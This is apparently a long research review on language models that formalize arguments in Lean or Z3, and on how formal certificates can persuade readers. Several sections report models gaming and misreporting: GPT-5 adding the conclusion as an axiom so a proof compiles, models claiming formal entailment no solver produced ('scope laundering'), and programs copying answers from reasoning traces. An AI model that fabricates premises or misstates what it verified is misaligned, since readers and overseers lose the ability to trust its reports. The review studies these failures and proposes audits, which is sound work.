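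Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming in single-pass generation. This is consistent with the incentive argument, because nobody rewarded the models for output that compiled during the experiment, and they could always answer "Uncertain" or "Failure".

### Fabricated axioms in the second stage

In two-stage generation, GPT-5 added axioms to the locked formalization in 107 cases, about 12% of its 909 runs. The researchers left out two that came from faulty problems and had the judge classify the other 105:

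| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge absent from the text | 17 |
| A claim with no basis in the text or common knowledge | 13 |
| An axiom that made the axioms contradictory | 12 |
| Another unfaithful change | 2 |
| A faithful change | 2 |

GPT-5 seems to have fabricated axioms after failed attempts. It fabricated them on 88 problems, and on 73 of these it did so only in some runs. On those 73, the runs with a fabricated axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, and the other runs took 1.31. DeepSeek-R1 changed the locked axioms only twice.

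The task may have encouraged this. About a third of the FOLIO problems have neither a proof nor a disproof, yet the second-stage prompt called for complete code with a valid proof, and its only example showed a success. "Uncertain" was still an allowed answer. The lack of a failure example cannot fully explain the behavior, because the nudged prompt lacked one too and the models still often reported failure. But in the second stage GPT-5 could not go back and correct a bad translation, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may have induced some of the unfaithfulness.

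Accuracy also fell in two-stage generation. Over three runs of the 69 FOLIO problems whose right answer is "Uncertain", GPT-5 wrongly gave a definite answer 13 times in the baseline condition and 90 times in two-stage generation. For DeepSeek-R1 the numbers were 12 and 55. DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed the locked axioms, so such changes can't explain its extra errors, which Kim and colleagues trace to the translation in the first stage.

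### Who won the most medals in Tokyo?

One FOLIO problem, Case 177, shows the difference between the two models. It has the premise "The United States won the most medals in Tokyo" and the conclusion that the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. The models translated these two sentences as follows:

```
-- GPT-5
axiom P3 : WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo
theorem goal : WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics

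-- DeepSeek-R1
axiom usMedals : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
theorem goal : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
```

GPT-5 kept the distinction between a place and an event, so its proof needed a premise connecting them: if an event takes place somewhere and a country wins the most medals there, that country wins the most medals at the event. In the second stage, GPT-5 added the conclusion as an axiom instead of this premise. Lean accepted the axiom, and GPT-5 then answered "Uncertain".

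DeepSeek-R1 replaced the place with the event in the premise, which made the premise identical to the goal. In its reasoning trace, the text it writes before its answer, the model noted that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". It chose the reading anyway, proved the theorem in the second stage without changing anything, and answered "True".

The dataset's answer is "True", so by that standard DeepSeek-R1 was right and GPT-5 was wrong. But GPT-5's answer more accurately reflected what it had proved from the text. The bridging premise is also unreliable as a general rule, since Tokyo has hosted the summer Games twice. Anyone who kept only GPT-5's Lean file, however, would have a certified proof of a conclusion left unproved in GPT-5's answer.

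The researchers could detect GPT-5's added axiom by comparing the files from the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 made a mistranslation, but its two files agreed, its answer was correct, and the judge missed the error.

### What the study could have missed

Comparing the final file with an earlier one revealed the 107 fabrications, but single-pass generation produces no earlier file. If a model fabricated an axiom in a single pass and still reached the right answer, neither a wrong answer nor, usually, a pair of opposite proofs would expose the fabrication. The judge examined a sample of correct answers, but the researchers warn that unfaithful formalizations may remain among the rest. Two-stage fabrication is therefore easier to detect, but we can't conclude that GPT-5 fabricates more often in two stages than in one.

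A model that had already worked out the right answer informally could easily make all its fabrications favor that answer. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested in November whether models work out answers in advance. They asked three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B, to write programs that would solve scheduling problems, logic puzzles and planning tasks. In 85% of 2,000 cases, the model had already begun solving the problem in its reasoning trace.

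Most programs then computed the answer from scratch, but 9% of those that ran took at least part of it from the trace, and some just printed it. When the trace's answer was right, all 26 such programs passed the output test, and when it was wrong, all 19 failed. Checking the answers would therefore have missed the 26 that passed. The 9% does not carry over to Kim and colleagues' experiment, because these were programs rather than proofs from stated premises.

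The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, also made mistakes. In 50 cases that the researchers checked by hand, it missed six errors and flagged some correct translations as unfaithful because they had a different but equivalent form. In Case 41, it missed that DeepSeek-R1 had translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the substitution in its trace and concluded "Uncertain" there, but it answered "True". The correct answer was "False".

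Other judges can be much worse. *FOL-Proof* (2026) reports that judges based on Mistral and Phi models accepted 98% and 96% of correct translations into logic on one dataset, but rejected only 5% and 11% of incorrect ones.

### Contracts and the solver Z3

Contracts are a good test of whether models add assumptions because they often leave out more of the premises they need than logic problems do. In *Know Your Limits* (June 2026), Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues took clauses from non-disclosure agreements and asked whether each one entailed a given claim, contradicted it or did neither, which they call "neutral".

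They first had to relabel the data, because the original labels reflected how people ordinarily read contracts. For example, one clause allows the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". This does not strictly entail that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement may not state the purpose of the disclosure. The relabelling moved 71 cases from "entailed" to "neutral" and 18 from "contradicted" to "neutral", while only 18 moved the other way.

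The paper's totals do not agree. The text describes 400 relabelled examples and a final set of 610, which includes altered versions of some of them, but the label counts in the table add up to 500, of which 295 are neutral. The paper gives the share of the most common label as 48%, which fits 295 out of 610, not 295 out of 500. If 400 is the right number of relabelled examples, 109 of them (27%) changed.

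Two annotators agreed on the strict label in 81% of cases, and most of their disagreements were about whether a claim was entailed or neutral.

The researchers compared several ways of classifying the cases. A model could answer directly from the text, with either the annotation guidelines or a more structured prompt. It could translate the text into formulas and then state what formal reasoning over them yields. Or it could write a program that passed the formulas to Z3, which decided the matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had these results:

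| How Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the cases | Accuracy | Neutral cases called "entailed", as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, annotation guidelines | 63.1% | 20.3% |
| Direct answer, structured prompt | 53.2% | 28.9% |
| Model's own verdict on its formulas | 83.0% | 8.9% |
| Z3's verdict | 74.5% | 3.9% |

Claude's Z3 figures need caution. Its accuracy of 74.5% implies an error rate of 25.5%, which the appendix also gives, but the six kinds of misclassification listed add up to only 12.0%, and none of its programs were unusable. Elsewhere the paper presents the same 25.5% as the rate of errors in Claude's Z3 code. For DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen2.5-72B, the misclassifications and unusable programs together match the stated error rates to within about half a percentage point.

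### Scope laundering

All five models sometimes gave a verdict of "entailed" or "contradicted" on their formulas when Z3 returned "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering*, meaning that the model presents a conclusion as the result of formal reasoning it did not carry out. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding invalid inputs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%.

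The researchers infer from this disagreement that the models were reasoning informally. An error in the program written for Z3 could also make the verdicts differ, so the rates may include cases in which the model reasoned correctly about its formulas.

A laundered verdict can still be correct about the contract. Claude's own verdicts matched the human labels more often than Z3's did, perhaps because Claude's understanding of the clause could make up for a missing formula. But a lawyer who reads "formally entailed" would wrongly believe the listed assumptions were sufficient and have no reason to look for the missing one.

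### Added premises, missing premises and honest reports

Both studies found that models fabricated premises, though under different instructions. GPT-5 added axioms although the prompt forbade it. Wang and colleagues' prompt told models to write out assumptions from the legal context, and some models added assumptions that the context didn't support. One formalization added permissions, duties to return material, and clauses that survive the end of the contract, none of which were in the text.

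Z3 sometimes returned "entailed" when the human label was "neutral". This happened in between 1.1% (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 12.6% (Qwen2.5-72B) of all cases. If those labels are right, something in the formalization made a proof succeed when it should have failed. This meets Kim and colleagues' definition of gaming, even though the prompt invited the models to add assumptions.

Missing premises were often the larger problem in the contracts. For all five models, Z3 returned "neutral" for entailed cases more often than it made the opposite mistake. With DeepSeek-V3.2, this happened in 21.5% of all cases. Such omissions only make the system too cautious. In case 177, however, DeepSeek-R1 lost the original premise by turning it into the conclusion, which made the proof succeed.

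The ICML 2026 listing for *Know Your Limits* describes the main difficulty as the unclear boundary between valid inference and unjustified assumption, rather than hallucination. Disagreements among the human annotators support this. Adding the conclusion as an axiom is clearly wrong, but it is debatable whether a formalizer may assume that an agreement states its own purpose.

The two studies give different impressions of how honestly models report their results. Kim and colleagues' models usually admitted that they had no proof, whereas Wang and colleagues' models often claimed formal results that Z3 did not confirm. The studies used different models and also checked their claims at different points. In the Lean experiment, a compiler tested every file, so a model could not pass off a missing proof as a finished one without changing the axioms or the theorem. The contract models gave their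 own verdicts, which nothing tested until the researchers ran Z3.

### Newer models

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 date from 2025, and no published study appears to have repeated the Lean experiment with their successors. The closest work on newer models, *Beyond Compilation* (2026), includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 but has them only translate statements into Lean, not prove them, so it doesn't test whether they would add an axiom to make a proof work.

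More capable models may need fabricated axioms less often because they find more of the proofs that exist. *Kevin* moved to a stronger base model partly for this reason, although that model still found ways to cheat. When the conclusion does not follow from the text, even a more capable model has to either report that or change the premises. Which it does depends on what its training rewarded and whether the prompt allows a negative answer.

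## How the appearance of formal rigour can persuade

A model that invents a premise to get its proof accepted does little harm if readers spot the premise. But a council that receives three pages of formulas, with a note that Lean has verified them, may simply conclude that heavy lorries should be barred. The worry can itself be put as an argument:

People who learn that a program has checked an argument become more confident in its conclusion, even if they have not examined its premises. A system built to persuade can choose premises that few readers will examine. Writing a valid argument takes less work than auditing its premises, so persuasive systems can spread badly supported conclusions faster than anyone can correct them.

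This argument is not valid without at least one more premise, such as that readers will not learn to ignore certificates. Of the stated premises, the one about readers' confidence has the least direct support, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

### Trust in the proof and trust in the conclusion

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the words "formally verified" or "proved" make people more likely to believe an argument written in ordinary prose. Researchers could test this directly by showing all participants the same weak argument, telling some that a program had verified it and others only that the conclusion follows from the premises, and comparing how strongly each group believes the conclusion.

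The closest evidence concerns irrelevant mathematics. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 American adults online with a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research reports. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The added sentence mentioned a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation whose symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

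On average, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without it. The effect depended on what they had studied:

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the added equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

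Only the last two groups showed a statistically significant effect, and 16 people with medical degrees are too few to show much either way. Individual ratings varied widely, and the overall advantage was less than a quarter of their standard deviation. The equation impressed people who had read over 100 research reports at least as much as it did those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson suspects that people without mathematical training cannot evaluate the equation and so give it the benefit of the doubt, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

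A more innocent explanation is that the extra sentence also told readers the researchers had built a model, so people who could not follow the equation may have given credit for the additional work. They were also rating the quality of the research, not whether they believed its findings.

Eriksson's result is suggestive at best, because no direct replication appears to exist and similar findings have a poor replication record. WGBH's *just seeing charts and graphs makes drug claims more credible* (2014) describes a study from that year in which 57 people read about a hypothetical drug, and those who also saw its chemical formula expected it to work for two hours longer. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat that study, which failed in 2018. Judging by its title, the attempt tested the study's finding about charts, so the result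 about the formula may never have been retested. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* records a failed replication of the finding that people prefer scientific explanations with logically irrelevant detail from a more basic science.

A certificate may also persuade readers in the way an expert's name does. *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* reports three experiments in which students and research mathematicians rated arguments. In some situations, both groups found an argument more persuasive when it carried an expert mathematician's name than when it was anonymous. The researchers propose that authority matters only when readers are already unsure about the argument's mathematical status. If certificates work the same way, they will have little effect on questions that readers can settle for themselves, such as whether the bridge argument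 is valid. They will have more effect on questions that readers are unsure about, such as whether lorries damage the arches, even though the certificate has no bearing on that.

However, people do not always confuse one kind of verification with another. In experiments with Twitter's badge for verified accounts, most users could distinguish an account's authenticity from a tweet's credibility, and the badge had no significant effect on whether they would share a tweet or act on it.

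When formal proofs took a lot of work, a proof gave readers some reason to trust the author's premises. Suppose that half of all authors are careful about their premises, and that 80% of the careful authors but only 20% of the careless ones would write a formal proof. Seeing a proof then raises the chance that the author was careful from 50% to 80%. Once a model can produce a proof for anybody in minutes, careless authors are as likely to have one as careful authors, and the chance stays at 50%. Readers who have not noticed this change will keep putting too much trust in arguments that come with formal proofs.

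In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields medallist, says that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too and would emphasize the wrong things, which could warn readers. According to Tao, AI has removed this warning because its proofs "will always look convincing", whether they are right or wrong.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, adds that even a correct proof can be too polished. In proofs written by people, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma often shows where the author struggled and the reader should slow down. AI-written text may make the routine and hard steps look equally easy. A list of formal premises has the same drawback. "Every heavy lorry damages the bridge" and "whatever damages the bridge should be barred" get one line each, with no sign of whether the author measured something, guessed,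 or worked backwards from the conclusion.

### Premises that few people examine

There is better evidence that AI systems can persuade people with claims that those people don't check. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which 6,923 people had text conversations with a human or an AI system without being told which. In the first three, the persuader argued for a position on British policy, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

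The toughest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people by an average of 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence relative to the control group, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

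The researchers attribute most of this advantage to the amount of information that AI can deliver. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems were no longer more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. They also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. This is a correlation between group averages, and the limits on the AI changed the length and pace of its messages as well as the number of claims.

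Accuracy seems to have made little difference to the listeners. How strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Five to ten months later, though, AI's persuasive effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

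The persuaders in these experiments wrote ordinary prose, and nobody tested what happens when a persuader adds a proof or a certificate. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open the possible explanation that people treat the number of arguments as a sign of how strong a case is. A long list of numbered premises could also make a case seem strong, but this is a guess.

If having more premises makes a deductive argument seem more convincing, that impression would be backwards. Separate reasons for a conclusion can add up, so 37 good ones may justify more belief than 12. But if a valid argument needs all 37 claims as premises, each one adds another chance of error. If the claims are independent and each is 95% probable, the chance that all of them are true is only about 15%.

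A persuader also doesn't need to say anything false. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7% of a chatbot's claims scored above the researchers' threshold for accuracy, and inaccurate claims were not the main source of its persuasive effect. A fact-checker can look up whether heavy lorries damage the bridge or whether the cement works depends on them, but not the premise that connects such a fact to what the council should do. That premise has to differ when two advocates obtain certificates for opposite conclusions. A system could therefore pass every fact check while relying on a premise that few people would accept if they thought about it.

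None of this shows that any existing system picks its premises because readers will overlook them. But a system could come to favour such premises without planning to. If developers trained a model on how much it persuaded readers, training would favour premises that readers don't question, much as rewarding a model for proofs that compile favours adding axioms. There is some evidence that warning people helps, since disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its effect.

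### Cheap proofs and expensive audits

A language model can make any argument valid in almost no time by adding an empty repair. Auditing the premises takes much longer. The graduate students who rated premises for *ReviewScore* needed more than 200 hours, even though they usually had the disputed paper in front of them. Auditing the premise about the bridge would require someone to go there and measure it with a gauge.

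In mathematics, producing an argument can already take less effort than assessing it. Tao describes the second round of First Proof, a project that gives AI systems research problems whose solutions have never appeared online. Seven of the ten problems received an acceptable solution from at least one of four systems, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each. Experts then had to referee the solutions. A website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős has received dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number of them, no expert has volunteered to check the proof, and several submitters say they are not qualified to do so themselves.

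Tao expects AI-written proofs to accumulate faster than people can verify them, and verified proofs to accumulate faster than anyone can write readable accounts of them. In *AI in math* (Vels, 2026), the mathematician Jim Portegies says that reviewers used to rely on authors to take responsibility for their results, so reviewers could concentrate on whether the work was interesting and important. He sees a strong temptation to trust well-formulated text, and doubts whether reviewers will do the more thorough checking that such text now requires.

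Proof checkers reduce this work for mathematicians. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* gives the example of a purported proof that arrives by letter from a stranger. Studying it line by line would take hours, but if the stranger had written it in a suitable formal language, a proof assistant could check the logic. Tao likewise told Live Science that forcing AI to write in a formally verified language would, in principle, solve most of the problem of convincing but wrong proofs. A proof checker would save little work on the bridge argument, because a councillor can check in a minute whether the conclusion follows from the two premises, and she would still have to commission the survey.

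Still, the comparison of effort is less one-sided than it looks. An auditor has to be satisfied with every premise to approve an argument, but needs to find only one bad premise to reject it. If the haulier has a recent engineer's report that finds no damage, he can rebut the bridge argument by emailing the report. Audits can also be reused. Once the council knows how heavy lorries affect the arches, it can use that finding to check later arguments about them, unless their author keeps changing the premises.

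### Language models as readers

Some of the readers of AI-written arguments will themselves be language models. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, built a benchmark called LoFa to measure how easily fallacious arguments change a model's answer to a factual question. It contains 1,952 questions and 19,492 arguments for wrong answers, each written to commit one of ten fallacies. For one question, the test runs as follows:

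1. The model names the most abundant element in the Earth's crust. The test continues only if it gives the right answer, oxygen.
2. The model reads a bare statement that the answer is not oxygen. If it gives in at this point, the test ends.
3. The model reads up to three fallacious arguments for the wrong answer and faces the original question again after each one.

The table shows how often the model switched to a wrong answer, as a share of the tests that reached the last step. Each figure is an average over four sets of questions. The paper's averages for GPT-4 partly repeat the results for one set, so the GPT-4 figures here are calculated from the paper's results for all four.

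| Model | Circular reasoning | Appeal to authority | Equivocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 23% | 41% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7% | 20% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 11% | 33% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 20% | 13% |

Circular arguments swayed these models less than appeals to authority did, but the circularity in LoFa can be very easy to spot. One of the arguments about oxygen claims that silicon is abundant because studies report it, and that studies report it because silicon is abundant. It even includes praise for its own circular logic. A model that resists this argument might still accept one with a premise that restates the conclusion in different words.

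The fallacies may not explain all of the wrong answers. Language models wrote the arguments from a mixture of true facts and invented ones, such as made-up studies, and the tested model could read three of these arguments after seeing the bare claim only once. The false evidence or the repetition may have led to some of the wrong answers. The models are also old. The researchers ran GPT-4 between May and July 2025, and their results for Llama suggest that larger models resist better on average, so current systems may do much better.

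The results for appeals to authority seem more relevant to certificates. On one set of questions, prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step improved its resistance to most fallacies by 7% to 13%, but slightly lowered its resistance to appeals to authority. Shen and colleagues did not test a label such as "verified in Lean", but if a model responds to it as it does to the name of a famous geologist, prompting the model to reason step by step might not help.

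LoFa is also about models that answer questions. Models that grade arguments could have the same weakness, and some judges in *FOL-Proof* approved far too many incorrect translations. But that experiment did not compare the same content with and without formal notation, so it cannot show whether the notation affected their judgments. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model judge would give a weak prose argument a higher score because it came with a proof.

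### How formalization can expose a weak premise

Formalization can also make a bad argument easier to reject. The original text about the bridge said that traffic that damages it "has no business being there", which a reader might accept without much thought. The formal version contains the premise "whatever damages the bridge should be barred". When the rule is stated this plainly, a reader is more likely to think of exceptions, including obvious ones like the salt spreader.

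The certificate also helps a councillor who rejects the conclusion, because she can spend all her time on the listed premises instead of searching the prose for a faulty step. *ReviewScore* offers some support for this, since most of the models it compared were better at spotting misinformed reviews when they rated the premises one at a time.

Tao's essay recalls a much larger case from mathematics. For centuries mathematicians worked without stating exactly what they assumed about sets and infinity, and unstated assumptions are hard to find fault with. Russell's paradox of 1901 showed that the usual assumptions contradicted one another. After three turbulent decades, the subject had explicit foundations that people could inspect, teach and eventually program into machines.

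Whether a formalization persuades readers or exposes flaws in the argument probably depends first on whether they can see the premises. If a website displays only "Formally verified: the council should bar heavy lorries", the label can persuade readers but gives them no premises to examine. There may not even have been a formal check, since some models report formal results that no solver produced. Most readers can find something to object to when the premises appear in plain English next to the verdict, but very few can when the premises appear only as Lean code.

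Readers are more likely to miss a bad premise in a long argument because their attention is limited. Suppose an argument has one bad premise and a reader has time to examine three premises, chosen at random. She is certain to examine the bad one if the argument has three premises, but her chance is only 7.5% if it has forty. Her chance is lower still if the author has put the bad premise in a definition that people tend to skip. Formalizing a bad argument should therefore make it less persuasive if it is short, but may make it more persuasive if it is long, because it looks thorough.

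Knowledge of logic and knowledge of the subject both matter, and a reader may have only one. Someone trained in logic knows that the certificate is conditional on the premises, and Eriksson's results suggest that people with mathematical training are less impressed by symbols. But a logician who has never seen the bridge can't tell whether lorries damage it, while the engineer can if somebody translates the formulas for her. A reader with neither kind of knowledge is the most likely to treat "verified" as "true", and showing her the premises may not help much.

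Not every reader has to find the fault, though. The haulier loses money if the council bars his lorries, so he has a reason to read all forty premises or pay somebody to, and a formal list lets him tell the council exactly which one he disputes. A certified argument is more likely to mislead when nobody has such a reason to check the premises, or when the people who do never receive the list.

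## What to check besides validity

A full list of premises is useful to the haulier only if he knows what to do with it. The audit below begins after the proof checker has finished. Programs can do most of the work in steps 2, 4 and 5, but the other steps need someone who can read the original text or knows the subject.

| Step | What it can catch | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every premise, axiom and definition | A conclusion hidden in a definition | Whether anything on the list is true |
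| 2. Remove the premises one at a time | Premises that the proof does not need | A false premise that it does need |
| 3. Mark what is absent from the text | Premises that the formalizer added | False claims that the author made |
| 4. Test for consistency | Premises that cannot all be true | A single false premise |
| 5. Test for circularity and vacuity | Empty repairs, and definitions that the proof never uses | Premises that people accept only because they like the conclusion |
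| 6. Translate back with neutral names | Mistranslations and misleading names | Accurate translations of false claims |
| 7. Seek independent support for each remaining premise | False and unsupported premises | Errors in the supporting sources |
| 8. Report the result as "if these premises, then this conclusion" | The impression that a program has checked the conclusion | Readers who skip the "if" |

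The order saves work. Nobody should commission a survey to support a premise that step 2 would have removed.

### The audit on a padded bridge argument

Suppose a model writes: "The bridge is 180 years old, and 6,000 vehicles cross it every day. Heavy lorries, meaning those over 18 tonnes, damage it. The council should bar them." The model then formalizes its argument, and Lean accepts the proof:

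> The bridge is 180 years old.  
> 6,000 vehicles cross the bridge every day.  
> Every heavy lorry damages the bridge.  
> Whatever damages the bridge should be barred.  
> So every heavy lorry should be barred.

Step 1 produces a list of four premises and the definition of "heavy". The auditor has to compile this list from the theorem's statement, not from Lean's list of axioms. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026), which proposes a formal language for AI agents that do science, would require a strict certificate to account for every premise it uses.

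In step 2, a solver finds that the argument is still valid without the bridge's age, and also without the traffic figure. Removing the premise about damage produces a counterexample, a heavy lorry that does no damage and should not be barred. Removing the last premise produces another, a lorry that does damage but should not be barred. The proof therefore needs only the last two premises.

When the auditor finds that a premise is unneeded, they must leave it out while testing the next. If the list also included "every lorry damages the bridge", the argument would stay valid if either premise about damage were removed, but not if both were. An auditor who put each one back before testing the other would wrongly conclude that the proof needs neither.

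Solvers can list the formulas that sufficed for a result, but the list may include unnecessary ones. *ProofPulse* (2026), a tool that shows which parts of a program its correctness proof depends on, found such formulas in Z3's lists and can remove them by the same kind of deletion. *SemantEq* (2026) checks for unused premises in proofs that Lean has already accepted. A proof that claims to derive statement B from statement A fails the audit if it never uses A.

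The two idle premises are true and easy to confirm, so they can make the argument look better supported than it is. A fact-checker could report that three of the four premises are well documented, even though the dispute is about the fourth. The bridge's age may still be relevant evidence, since old masonry could be one reason to expect damage. In that case, it belongs in step 7.

Step 3 marks "whatever damages the bridge should be barred", which is not in the text. *Theoria* (2026), a system for checking informal reasoning, requires everything in the starting state except the goal to appear in the problem or restate it without any reasoning. Under that requirement, the bridge argument would have no valid version, so the auditor keeps the added rule but attributes it to the formalizer until the author agrees to it.

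The premises pass step 4, even with the added assumption that there is at least one heavy lorry. In step 5, the rule again passes the strict circularity test, and the vacuity test shows that the proof never uses the 18-tonne figure.

For step 6, the auditor replaces the predicate names with letters, so that the argument reads "every K is L, and every L is M, so every K is M". Someone who has not seen the original then writes the premises in English from the definitions and glosses, and the auditor compares this version with the original. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) has a useful checklist for comparing a formula with its sentence, which covers reversed conditionals, the scope of "not", "every" and "some", wrong numbers, and possibilities stated as facts, such as "damages" for "can damage". It treats omissions separately. Here the comparison shows that "heavy lorries" has become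 "every heavy lorry", so the author should confirm that "every" is what was meant.

Two premises reach step 7. If the only evidence of damage is an engineer's report on lorries over 40 tonnes, the council can commission tests of lighter lorries or narrow the argument to lorries over that weight. No document supports the rule about barring, so the councillors have to test it against other cases, such as the salt spreader. A language model could help find such cases, but models that judged the premises of peer reviews often disagreed with human annotators.

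If the council narrows the argument, the report in step 8 might read:

If every lorry over 40 tonnes damages the bridge, and whatever damages the bridge should be barred, then every lorry over 40 tonnes should be barred. The first premise rests on the engineer's report. The formalizer added the second, and nobody has defended it yet.

People still have to judge whether the movement the engineer measured counts as damage in the rule's sense, and whether the rule is acceptable.

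### Amazon's system for checking answers against a policy

The added rule was suspicious because the formalizer wrote it knowing which conclusion it had to support. One safeguard is to fix the rules before anybody asks the question. Amazon sells a system of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks or ARc, which checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the system and report its accuracy. All but one of them work for Amazon Web Services, so these are the vendor's own figures. The system works as follows:

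1. A language model translates the policy, passage by passage, into logical rules and variables with glosses. The system merges variables that have similar meanings.
2. People can vet the rules. The system helps them by pointing out contradictions, generating test cases, and displaying the rules in English built from fixed templates, which leaves a language model no chance to embellish them.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion, using the policy's variables.
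4. A solver compares the three translations. By default, all three must agree.
5. The solver then tests whether the rules and premises entail the conclusion. If they do, and the premises do not contradict the rules, the verdict is "Valid".

In one example, a park charges $37.50 in the low season. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether she can get in, and it wrongly says no. With the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, she would pay $35.75, which is more than she has. But the park also sells credits worth a dollar each for 60 cents. Using them reduces her discount to 25%, which makes the fee before tax $38.125. She can pay $15 of that with credits that cost her $9, which brings her total with tax to about $35.34. The solver found this counterexample, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

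An and colleagues report that ARc "exceeds 99% soundness". They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, which is unrelated to whether an argument or a proof system is sound. In the main test, ARc made 1,689 decisions and wrongly approved 10 answers, which gives 99.4%. But it approved only 179 answers, so about one in 18 of its "Valid" verdicts was wrong. It approved only 15% of the answers it should have approved.

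A system that approved nothing would score 100% on the measure An and colleagues use. They acknowledge that it rewards abstention but defend it because their customers want to know how often a chatbot's answer will be wrongly approved. A customer who has just received a "Valid" answer would care more about the one-in-18 figure.

The test data are not public. The researchers made most of the wrong answers by altering the conditions attached to correct ones, and warn that chatbots may make different mistakes. Nobody had vetted the rules used in this test. In a small study of Ryanair's customer service policy, several hours of vetting raised the number of correct approvals from 11 to 20 out of a possible 44 and cut wrong approvals from two to none. The people doing the vetting had already seen about two-thirds of the test cases, so the improvement may be smaller on questions they haven't seen.

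Vetting also revealed problems that no solver could resolve. Under the airline's policy, passengers may be entitled to a refund after a five-hour delay, but the policy doesn't specify whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight, so someone at the airline has to decide.

If the council had adopted the rule about damage last year, as part of a general policy on bridges, nobody could accuse the formalizer of inventing it to get lorries barred. The haulier could look it up and see what else it covers. The rule might still be bad, and ARc would apply it anyway. ARc also accepts the facts in the conversation unless they contradict the policy, so it does not check whether the visitor to the park is a senior.

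### How safety engineers separate logic from evidence

Safety engineers have long had to combine strict reasoning with uncertain evidence. Regulators expect catastrophic failures in airliners to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone would take around 115,000 years to show this, according to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). Engineers therefore write an *assurance case*, a structured argument from evidence about the design, tests and inspections to a claim such as "this system is safe".

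Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, distinguishes *logic doubt* about whether a safety case's claim follows from its premises from *epistemic doubt* about whether those premises are true. He thinks provers can largely eliminate logic doubt, which would free reviewers to focus on the premises. His example of a formal proof without a safety case is his own verification of the ontological argument, whose conclusion "will cause most readers to examine its premises".

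*Assurance 2.0*, the method that Robin Bloomfield and Rushby have since developed, keeps the logic as simple as possible. Every reasoning step must be deductive, and complicated proofs are done outside the case and cited in it as evidence. Checking validity then only requires inspecting a diagram to confirm that all its parts are connected, that it has a single top claim, and that every branch ends in evidence or a labelled assumption.

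The premises cannot be certain, so the method requires the case to be *indefeasible*, meaning that its developers have looked for every credible doubt and are confident that none of those remaining would change the decision. Some doubts concern the step from what somebody measured to what the case has to show. "The arch moved two millimetres under the lorry" is a measurement, but "the lorry damaged the arch" also depends on a theory of how arches fail. Assurance 2.0 separates the two in the argument so that a reliable measurement isn't treated as enough to establish the damage.

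Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, also require evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation. One of the measures they describe compares how likely the evidence e is if the claim c is true with how likely it is if c is false:

> [P(e if c) − P(e if not c)] ÷ [P(e if c) + P(e if not c)]

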